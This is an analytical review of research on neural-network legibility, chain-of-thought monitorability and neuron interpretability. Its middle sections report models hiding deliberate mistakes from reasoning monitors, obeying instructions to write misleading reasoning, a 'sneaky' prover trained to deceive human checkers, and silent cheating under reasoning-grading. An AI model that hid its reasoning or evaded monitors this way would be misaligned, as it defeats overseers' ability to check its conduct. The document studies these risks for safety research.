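Two of Kumar's co-authors tested whether disorder has practical costs. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied how networks lose old knowledge when they train on something new. Their simplest network computes

y = k · (max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

which is k times the absolute value of x. A single weight, k, controls the slope on both sides of zero. If training on positive numbers changes k, the negative side changes to match, and it recovers when k returns to its old value. A network that learned each side separately has no such link.

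Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a new slope and back, using only positive numbers, and then measured the error on negative ones. The hand-built networks forgot much less than ordinarily trained ones if the slope changed in small steps. Picbreeder's networks had the same advantage when the researchers trained them to open the skull's mouth or alter the butterfly's wings, but not when the new picture had an arbitrary X painted on one side.

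In a better-controlled experiment, Lehman and Stanley gave ordinary networks an extra penalty when neurons responded differently to mirror-image points of the butterfly. This reduced later forgetting by 47%, while penalising differences across the wrong axis made forgetting worse. The result is a small but fairly clear example of the constraint route, because a constraint that people understand improved later learning. But as with the DNA model, someone had to know the right symmetry beforehand.

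Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, try to avoid that requirement. They train a second, smaller network to compress the activations of the first, and the first network minimises

task loss + λ(t) · compression error

where λ(t) starts at zero and rises during training. The first network then has a reason to develop regular activations, which are easier to compress. The second network learns only from the activations it already compresses best, so it doesn't adapt to the irregular ones.

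They tested this on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. A small transformer typically memorised its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the extra pressure, it generalised in about one twelfth as many steps. The saving in compute is smaller, because each step also trains the second network. Sheppard and colleagues show that neuron activations are visibly more regular in a butterfly network, but that doesn't necessarily make them readable.

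### Evidence from large models

The evidence from language models is much less direct. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. They also cite studies of models' internals, which found that a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules about particular squares, and that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using rough estimates.

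These examples are consistent with fractured knowledge, but GPT-3 could have failed for other reasons, and GPT-4 got the animal sum right. Kumar and colleagues reply that more training may hide a fracture without repairing it, as in the skull. That is possible, but then neither a correct answer nor a wrong one can show whether a model's knowledge is fractured. To find out, researchers would need to compare how well two large models with the same loss but different internal organisation learn something new. Lehman and Stanley say they have no method ready for training frontier models.

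### What the division itself contributes

In a mixture of experts, the effect of division is hard to separate from the effect of size. A dense model with all 26.7 billion parameters would use about seven times as much compute per token, so researchers can't match both size and compute. The extra parameters probably account for much of the gain, and division lets the model have them without a matching rise in compute. Engram is better evidence that division itself helps, because the two models compared had the same number of parameters and used the same compute. Its gain was much smaller, about an 8% reduction in training compute.

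People can say what Engram's table does because engineers gave it one job. They can read many neurons in MoE-X and Picbreeder's networks because they can check their interpretations against a chessboard or a picture. In a commercial mixture of experts, the router assigns the work and developers judge the result by its cost and performance, so they have good reason to keep dividing their models but little reason to make the divisions meaningful. MoE-X's simplest change, setting negative activations to zero, might still appeal to them if it has as little downside in a large model as it did in chess.

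## Does readable reasoning help a model think?

Sparse, concept-based and modular designs try to make part of a network readable. Chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, is outside the network and is the most widely used readable representation in AI. Models that write out their reasoning solve much harder problems than models that answer at once, and people can usually read what they write. The benefit may come from the writing and owe little to its readability, even though chain of thought looks like the biggest case of legibility and capability improving together.

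### Why writing steps down helps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many calculations in sequence before it produces a token. It can then start again at the first layer with that token as part of its input. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each step of a problem depends on the one before. The calculation can pass through at most 100 layers if the model answers at once, but up to a million if it writes 10,000 tokens first. The text also works as memory, because the model can look back at a result it wrote thousands of tokens earlier.

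In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that if a harmful task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the model has to put some of its plan into text, where a monitor can read it. They describe this as an opportunity for safety that may not last.

The first striking results came in 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples in the prompt of a large model called PaLM. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Kojima and colleagues then raised another model's accuracy on the same test from 10.4% to 40.7% by adding only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

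Wei and colleagues also tested whether any extra text would help. A second model scored 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out its steps first. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before answering and 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer. So the text helped only when it contained the steps and came before the answer.

### What reinforcement learning changed

In 2022 the models imitated the way people write out solutions. Reasoning models learn partly by trial and error. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results with this method to mid-2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe (Raschka, 2026,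 *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*).

DeepSeek first tried this without showing the model any worked solutions. The model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a hard mathematics competition. But its reasoning was often difficult to read and switched between languages, because the reward depended only on the answer and a simple format, not on readability.

For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. In a later test on a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell a little. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read. The reward is a superficial measure of readability, since a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still not explain the answer.

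Reasoning models are therefore readable mostly as a by-product of how they are trained. Before reinforcement learning, they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so their first attempts at reasoning resemble it. Reinforcement learning then builds on whatever works. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines cases in which reinforcement learning made reasoning easier to monitor without rewarding monitorability. The effect depended on the training data, and models that reasoned better were not necessarily easier to monitor.

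### Whether the text has to make sense to people

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 reasoning models. Many drifted into text that neither people nor other models could follow, especially on harder questions, before giving a clear answer. When Jose made models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%.

That suggests the strange passages helped the model answer correctly. But when Jose had a model attempt the same question many times, the less legible attempts were no more or less accurate than the others. The passages could be a private shorthand, or a harmless habit that training never removed. Deleting them also leaves the model with text unlike anything it saw in training, which could hurt accuracy even if the deleted words meant nothing.

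*Beyond Semantics* (2025) shows more clearly that reasoning steps can be useful even when their meaning doesn't fit the problem. Some small transformers learned to solve mazes from step-by-step records of a search algorithm, while others learned from records that belonged to different mazes. The models trained on mismatched records did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar problems. Nobody knows whether this holds for large models, which rely on the meaning of words far more than a maze solver does.

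The reasoning that helps a model most can also be hard for people to interpret. Bhambri and colleagues (2025) trained models on several styles of reasoning and asked 100 people how easy each was to interpret. Training on DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning gave the best performance, but people rated it the least interpretable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that an argument may be hard to follow even when each step looks coherent, because the text can leave out a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in.

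### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A developer who wants reasoning that others can check can train for it directly. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right. Its accuracy rose, but people with limited time to check its solutions made nearly twice as many mistakes as they had when checking solutions from less heavily trained models.

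They then set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier trains on both kinds and learns to tell them apart, and then the next round begins. After several rounds, people were better at checking the helpful solutions too, although no person had taken part in the training. But people were worse at checking the sneaky solutions, so the game had also produced a model that was good at deceiving them.

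The prover gained about half as much accuracy as it did when the researchers trained it for correctness alone, a difference they called a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model to find correct answers in whatever way works best, and a second to rewrite those solutions so that a weaker checker can follow them.

The rewritten solution may not resemble how the first model found the answer. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how it was found. If the proof is formal, a simple program can check every line. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But someone who wants to know why a model recommended a loan or disabled a safeguard needs the actual reasons,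 and a translator trained to be convincing may not supply them.

### Formulas and programs

Scientists have long expressed solutions as legible equations. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer and colleagues (2020) extracted an equation from a neural network. They had simulations of dark matter, which gathers in clumps called halos, and wanted to predict the density around each halo from nearby halos.

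Their network computes a "message" from each neighbouring halo, adds the messages up and makes a prediction from the total. A penalty during training pushed most of the numbers in each message to zero. The researchers then ran a program that searches for short formulas to imitate what remained. One result had the form

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here δᵢ is the density around halo i, Mᵢ and Mⱼ are the masses of the halo and its neighbour, rᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the Cs are constants. Heavier and closer neighbours count for more, as a physicist would expect.

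To test the formula outside the range of the training data, the researchers left out the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings and repeated the process. These are the average errors:

| | Training data | Denser regions left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula did worse than the network on familiar data but much better on unfamiliar data. A network can fit details of its training examples in ways that may make its predictions unreliable outside their range. A short formula can't fit as many details, so it has to fit the overall pattern. This is a good example of the constraint route, but it comes from one problem in physics, where simple laws are unusually common.

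Programs offer a similar advantage in mathematics problems. In *PAL* (2022), the same language model either reasoned in English and did the arithmetic itself, or wrote a short Python program that a computer ran. On GSM8K, the programs scored 72% and the English reasoning about 66%. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, the programs still scored about 61%, while the English reasoning fell below 25%. Much of that gap comes from the computer's reliable arithmetic, so the result is evidence for the benefit of exact execution at least as much as for that of legibility.

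Whether writing a program works better than predicting the answer directly depends on the problem. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same training problems to train one network to write a program for each visual puzzle and another to predict the answer directly. Programs did better on puzzles that required precise counting or several rules at once, while direct prediction did better on puzzles that depended on fuzzy visual judgements. Using both worked best because they solved rather different puzzles. A readable rule probably generalises better when the problem has a short rule to find.

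### Reasoning in internal vectors

Text carries much less information per step than a model's activations can. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each has room for about 65,000. A model that fed its activations back into itself, instead of choosing a token at each step, could in principle pass on thousands of times more information.

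Hao and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They used the small model GPT-2, with these results in per cent:

| Method | School mathematics | Logic puzzles that require search |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning in vectors | 34.1 | 97.0 |

Reasoning in vectors worked very well on the puzzles, perhaps because one vector can represent several possible next steps, whereas a sentence usually commits to one. Text was still better for mathematics. The model also needed text to learn to reason in vectors. The researchers first trained it on written steps, then replaced them with vectors a few at a time. Without that preparation, vector reasoning scored 14.4% on mathematics, lower than when the model answered immediately.

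Another approach, called a looped transformer or recurrent depth, passes the activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes InfiLoop, a looped model with only seven million parameters. It solved 97.9% of a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, it solved 13.6% with two attempts per puzzle, more than earlier models of its kind.

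Earlier looped models had a problem that Liu calls latent overthinking. They overwrote correct partial solutions with noisy updates, and sometimes undid a finished puzzle. InfiLoop learns which earlier results to keep. A model that reasons in text gets some of this protection automatically, because later steps can't erase the words it has already written.

Text has another advantage in training. A written example already contains every earlier word, so the hardware can process all its positions at once, while a model has to compute internal vectors one at a time. These advantages don't depend on people reading the text, and they may explain why large developers have kept text as the main medium for long reasoning. Engineers could find ways around them, as Liu did with the overwriting.

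### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the worry that this was a step towards models whose reasoning nobody can read. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, replied that the longest chain of calculations in current frontier models, including Astra, is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth of the 100-layer model in the example would allow 200 layers of unwritten calculation, far fewer than the million that 10,000 written tokens allow.

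Astra is nevertheless clearly harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of mathematics problem, in human time, that the model solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeying an instruction about how to write its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
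| Deliberate mistakes that a monitor of the reasoning catches when the model has orders to hide them | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The institute warned that the 30.9 minutes may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The second row matters because a model that can control what it writes can also leave things out. In one example, a tester asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

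OpenAI also tested monitors when nobody was asking Astra to hide anything. It used a score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that multiplies the share of positive cases a monitor detects by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. In three of the test settings, the gap largely closed when Astra's reasoning was as long as Sol's. In two others, the gap remained because Astra gave plausible reasons for its answer but left out what had influenced it.

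Monitors still work much better when they see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, mentioning that a monitor would read its reasoning made Astra write less, and some of its successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor with access to its actions caught every one. While writing code, Astra also couldn't secretly solve mathematics problems that required at least 1,000 tokens of work, which supports the argument by Korbak and colleagues about hard tasks.

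Mowshowitz thinks this is less reassuring than it sounds. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), he compares the model to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook, but can still use it to write down train times if he leaves out the purpose of the trips. A model might likewise work through the innocent-looking parts of a plan in text and the incriminating part without writing it down.

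People disagree about why monitorability fell. OpenAI attributes it mainly to greater capability, and is fairly confident that neither the architecture nor direct grading of the reasoning explains it. Such grading can reduce monitorability, though. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a report of a small Google training run in which it made silent cheating more common. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping is responsible, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs less space to correct them. Mowshowitz replies that the change is too large for greater capability to explain. Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to solve 5- to 9-minute problems without writing out its reasoning, but it can solve 30-minute problems that way.

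Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had improved at unwritten reasoning, which fits the same trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which according to the card was even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

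### When readable reasoning stops paying

Developers may lose readable reasoning without deciding to give it up. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* found that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it falls whenever a model gets better at predicting text, and nearly every improvement in basic training is meant to make models better at that. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that the relationship OpenAI found is consistent, and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures.

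Shorter reasoning is also cheaper. At $40 per million output tokens, Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, a task with 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs 80 cents. If another model at the same price needs only 5,000 tokens for the same answer, the customer pays 20 cents and waits less. Customers will notice the saving, and few would have read the other 15,000 tokens. They do value a clear final answer, and Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than earlier versions, but a model can write a clear answer after reasoning that nobody can follow.

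Developers therefore have a strong incentive to let models reason in writing, but only a weak one to keep that writing readable. The gains from 2022 onwards came from the extra steps and memory that writing provides. As long as text is the most efficient way to provide them, competition will keep reasoning in text, though not necessarily in clear prose. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra already reasons in a compressed style, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. If internal vectors become more efficient for long problems, the same competition will push developers to use them instead.

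The formula for dark matter is different because its readable form produced the better predictions. A scientist who replaced it with the original network would lose accuracy in the densest regions, so it would be hard to keep the gain without the legibility. Nobody has shown that a language model's performance depends on ordinary readable prose in this way.

Developers could train models to keep their reasoning informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought Z carries information about its output Y, measured as the mutual information I(Z; Y). The method needs no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But a chain of thought can predict an output well without being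 easy for a person to read.

OpenAI has a safety reason to spend money on keeping its models' reasoning readable, because it relies on that reasoning to investigate incidents and to support its claims about its models' alignment. It has promised not to let its ability to monitor its models decline further, beyond an unspecified limit, unless it finds new ways to show that they behave well outside training. A competitor that relies less on reading its models' reasoning would have less to lose by letting it become unreadable.

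## Do networks become clearer as they improve?

Models' written reasoning has become harder to monitor, but some researchers think the networks behind it have become easier to read. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made this case in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped persuade the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but he now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. If he is right, engineers who only wanted better performance have accidentally made networks more legible, which is the by-product route.

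### The neuron for cats and cars

Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely. One of its neurons, which responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron. Researchers had studied such neurons by generating the picture that activates each one most strongly. The journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that these pictures misled them. The network had trained on so many images of cats and dogs that the generated pictures tended to include whiskers and fur even when the neuron detected something else.

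Cammarata's team constrained the generated pictures to activate the network more as real photographs do. They also looked at what gives the neuron its most negative values. They concluded that it detects V shapes, such as a fox's face, a flame or the spray from a fireboat, and responds negatively to round things.

A second famous example was a circuit that seemed to store information about cars in a group of dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks those neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which helps recognise both dogs and cars. He says he knows of no other published circuit with the pattern that superposition predicts.

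The most important result for capability concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers originally found almost no neurons they could easily interpret. Cammarata trained versions with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Designers had introduced these improvements to help deep layers learn. The best-known improvement of this kind is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, but the newer ConvNeXt uses them throughout, and Cammarata's team found that more than 99% of the neurons in its last layer were also easy to interpret.

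Cammarata attributes the messy neurons to faults in the old architecture that made the later layers "overflow". A missing bypass could plausibly do this, because each layer would have to use some neurons to pass along information from earlier layers. On this account, the messy neurons were a learning failure, and fixing that failure improved both performance and legibility.

The jump from almost none to nearly all overstates the architecture's effect, because the tools improved too. According to 高, even the original InceptionV1 looks much more readable with the new tools. But Cammarata still gets messy deep layers when he retrains the original design, so better tools can't explain the whole difference.

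To test what happens when a network has too few neurons, he also cut one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons led to superposition, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead each responded to a broader category, and one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

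This test is less decisive than it looks because curves appear in almost every photograph, and the toy network of Elhage and colleagues packed features together only when they were rare. Cammarata's other test is more relevant because it covers the last layer, which contains rarer concepts. He trained the improved network at sizes spanning a factor of 300 and found it broadly legible at every size. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

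### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it mixed unrelated things, although each step followed from the one before.

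This makes the neuron less mysterious but not necessarily more predictable. Someone who knows it detects "iy" wouldn't guess "do it yourself" without seeing examples or watching the neuron develop.

To count jobs in a language model, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A block of neurons changes the residual stream, the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, as follows:

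h_new = h + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is a fixed list of weights. When aᵢ is negative, the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction, so it can do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Cammarata calls these its two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

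Counting poles instead of neurons raises the score, because a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative counts as two successes, although it is polysemantic in the usual sense. The result also depends on the audit's cutoff for weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an audit that includes the weak responses may count more than one function. Cammarata also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two.

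Some other errors make neurons look less coherent than they are. The auditing tool used only the text before each activation, so it listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In the small samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He included the figure because early readers wanted a rough number, and he doesn't think its exact value matters much.

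### Tests of the neurons

Other researchers had already found that neurons were better units of analysis than commonly thought. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al.) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. About a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model did a grammar task.

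In November, Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts, which raised the loss by 2.9%, an increase they call modest. In the scaling formula with α = 0.05, that increase is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of about 1.8 if all of the loss is reducible, and by more if some of it isn't. So the weak activations contribute something, and they are also the ones people can describe least precisely.

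Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by the other neurons that caused them and used them. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict its behaviour:

- It could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
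- When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off.
- Agents could write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests use a description to predict or control something, which makes them much better tests of legibility than asking whether the description sounds right. The first is fairly easy, though, because random text seldom resembles the text that activates a neuron, so a vague description may pass. Rare roles are another problem. One neuron usually has to do with Colorado but occasionally has a role involving tornadoes, and a description that mentioned only Colorado would be right nearly all the time. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

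Goodfire sells interpretability, so its conclusion is more credible because researchers at Anthropic reached a similar one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", which is the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper.

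By this standard, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can meet the standard and still have more than one job. The John neuron meets it, but someone who knows only that the neuron promotes "John" can't tell which fact the model is recalling. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

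In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Adding a neuron's output to a model's activations steered the model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training. Neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That is still a good result for tools that need no training or labels.

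The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. In another test, Shone and Dunlap examined methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how it was hidden.

### More neurons for every token

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models. The test finds the smallest share of neurons a model can keep for each token without its loss rising more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

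But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs for each token is about

36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20

times as large. The other families showed smaller increases:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
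| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Reading descriptions of the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take a person 33 days, at one every ten seconds without a break. Most questions about a model don't require reading them all. A hundred neurons controlled the grammar task, for example, and software can do much of the reading. Still, if legibility means how much a person can understand with reasonable effort, a larger model can have clearer neurons and be less legible as a whole.

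inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure made Goodfire's model look sparser than it is. Goodfire had left alone an expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, up from 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent clarity came from the router, which sends each expert similar tokens. When the researchers grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

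### Why readable neurons are not an understood network

Several researchers thought the enthusiasm for Cammarata's essay went too far. MIT Technology Review collected some of their reactions, which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford, who favours interpretability work that leads to better models, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. He also complained that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural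 Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a function that someone can describe. Hilton's figure is for how much of the model's computation people can explain, which includes how the neurons work together. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form about 900 billion possible pairs. Most pairs won't matter, but researchers have to find the ones that do. Cammarata agrees that combinations of neurons remain an open question and that his findings are not a complete solution.

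The neurons also communicate through a much narrower channel, the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical transformer probably has superposition in this stream but not in its neurons. All the neurons write to the same few thousand numbers, so the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors expects that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. This would reconcile Cammarata's results with the older theory, and it would mean that individual neurons are clear but the information passed between them is hard to interpret. Attention heads need a separate explanation.

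A network can have a clear description for every neuron and still have the disorder that Kumar and colleagues describe. For example, it might have learned addition several separate times.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how far the results apply to their unreleased models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the work to transfer, but perhaps only until fully recurrent designs become standard. Goodfire found similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, so size alone doesn't seem to be an obstacle.

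### A curve with a dip in it

An older conjecture, associated with Cammarata's former co-author Chris Olah, is that legibility changes direction as models improve. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat better ones are harder to read because they have learned muddled versions of the concepts they need. As models approach human ability, their concepts become sharper and more like ours, so legibility rises again. Beyond that point it may fall, because the most useful concepts may be ones people don't have.

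InceptionV1 and its successors seem to show networks recovering from the dip in interpretability. According to 高, Cammarata told readers of his essay that better models are easier to interpret. But his own experiments suggest that the less readable networks were hard to interpret because of a faulty architecture. If so, a weak model with a sound architecture should be readable too, and his improved networks were readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. On that evidence, there may be no dip, at least in image classifiers.

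Whether language models appear to become clearer as they grow depends on the measure. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. Steerling's concept measures also improve with size. One curve may not be enough to describe a system whose neurons become clearer while its written reasoning becomes harder to follow.

For a proper test, researchers would train a series of models with the same architecture and data but different amounts of compute. They would study every model with the same tools and for the same amount of time, because better tools can make newer models look clearer. They would then use their descriptions to predict how each model behaves on unfamiliar text, or how it changes when a neuron is switched off. To separate capability from size, they would also need models of equal size with different levels of performance. The idea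 that legibility eventually falls is best tested in a field where AI is already much better than people, such as chess. It would gain support if the neurons that matter most for the strongest moves were also the hardest to describe.

### If clarity comes free

If improving performance also makes neurons readable, developers don't need a reward for legible design. The legible model's compute ratio is then 1 or lower, because it is the best model available. The remaining work is analyzing the model, which someone still has to do.

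Describing neurons may be fairly cheap. At an invented price of one dollar per neuron, having an agent describe every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would cost about $1.3 million. A developer might not have to repeat all of that work after further training, since Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons had already learned. Describing neurons could also save the compute that large sets of sparse autoencoders require. A commenter on a summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) pointed out that researchers could now trace circuits in the original network without first training substitutes for its parts.

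This supports the view that interpretability can pay for itself, because the tools get cheaper while the benefits stay the same. It doesn't settle who will fund work that a developer has no commercial reason to do. Ten days after Shone and Dunlap's posts appeared, Lindsey announced that the Anthropic team was moving away from complete decomposition, so even a laboratory with new evidence that neurons are readable was not planning to read them all.

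When networks become clearer without interpretability work, secrecy is less useful to people who worry about capabilities. Anyone can download an open model and study its neurons, so withholding a method for untangling them would protect very little. On the other hand, the architectural improvements came before anyone could interpret the networks, so in this case at least, developers didn't need interpretability to make progress.

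If Cammarata is right, sceptics can no longer argue that legible designs sacrifice capability. They can still argue that a full analysis takes too much work, and that clean neurons are a by-product that may disappear with the next efficient architecture.

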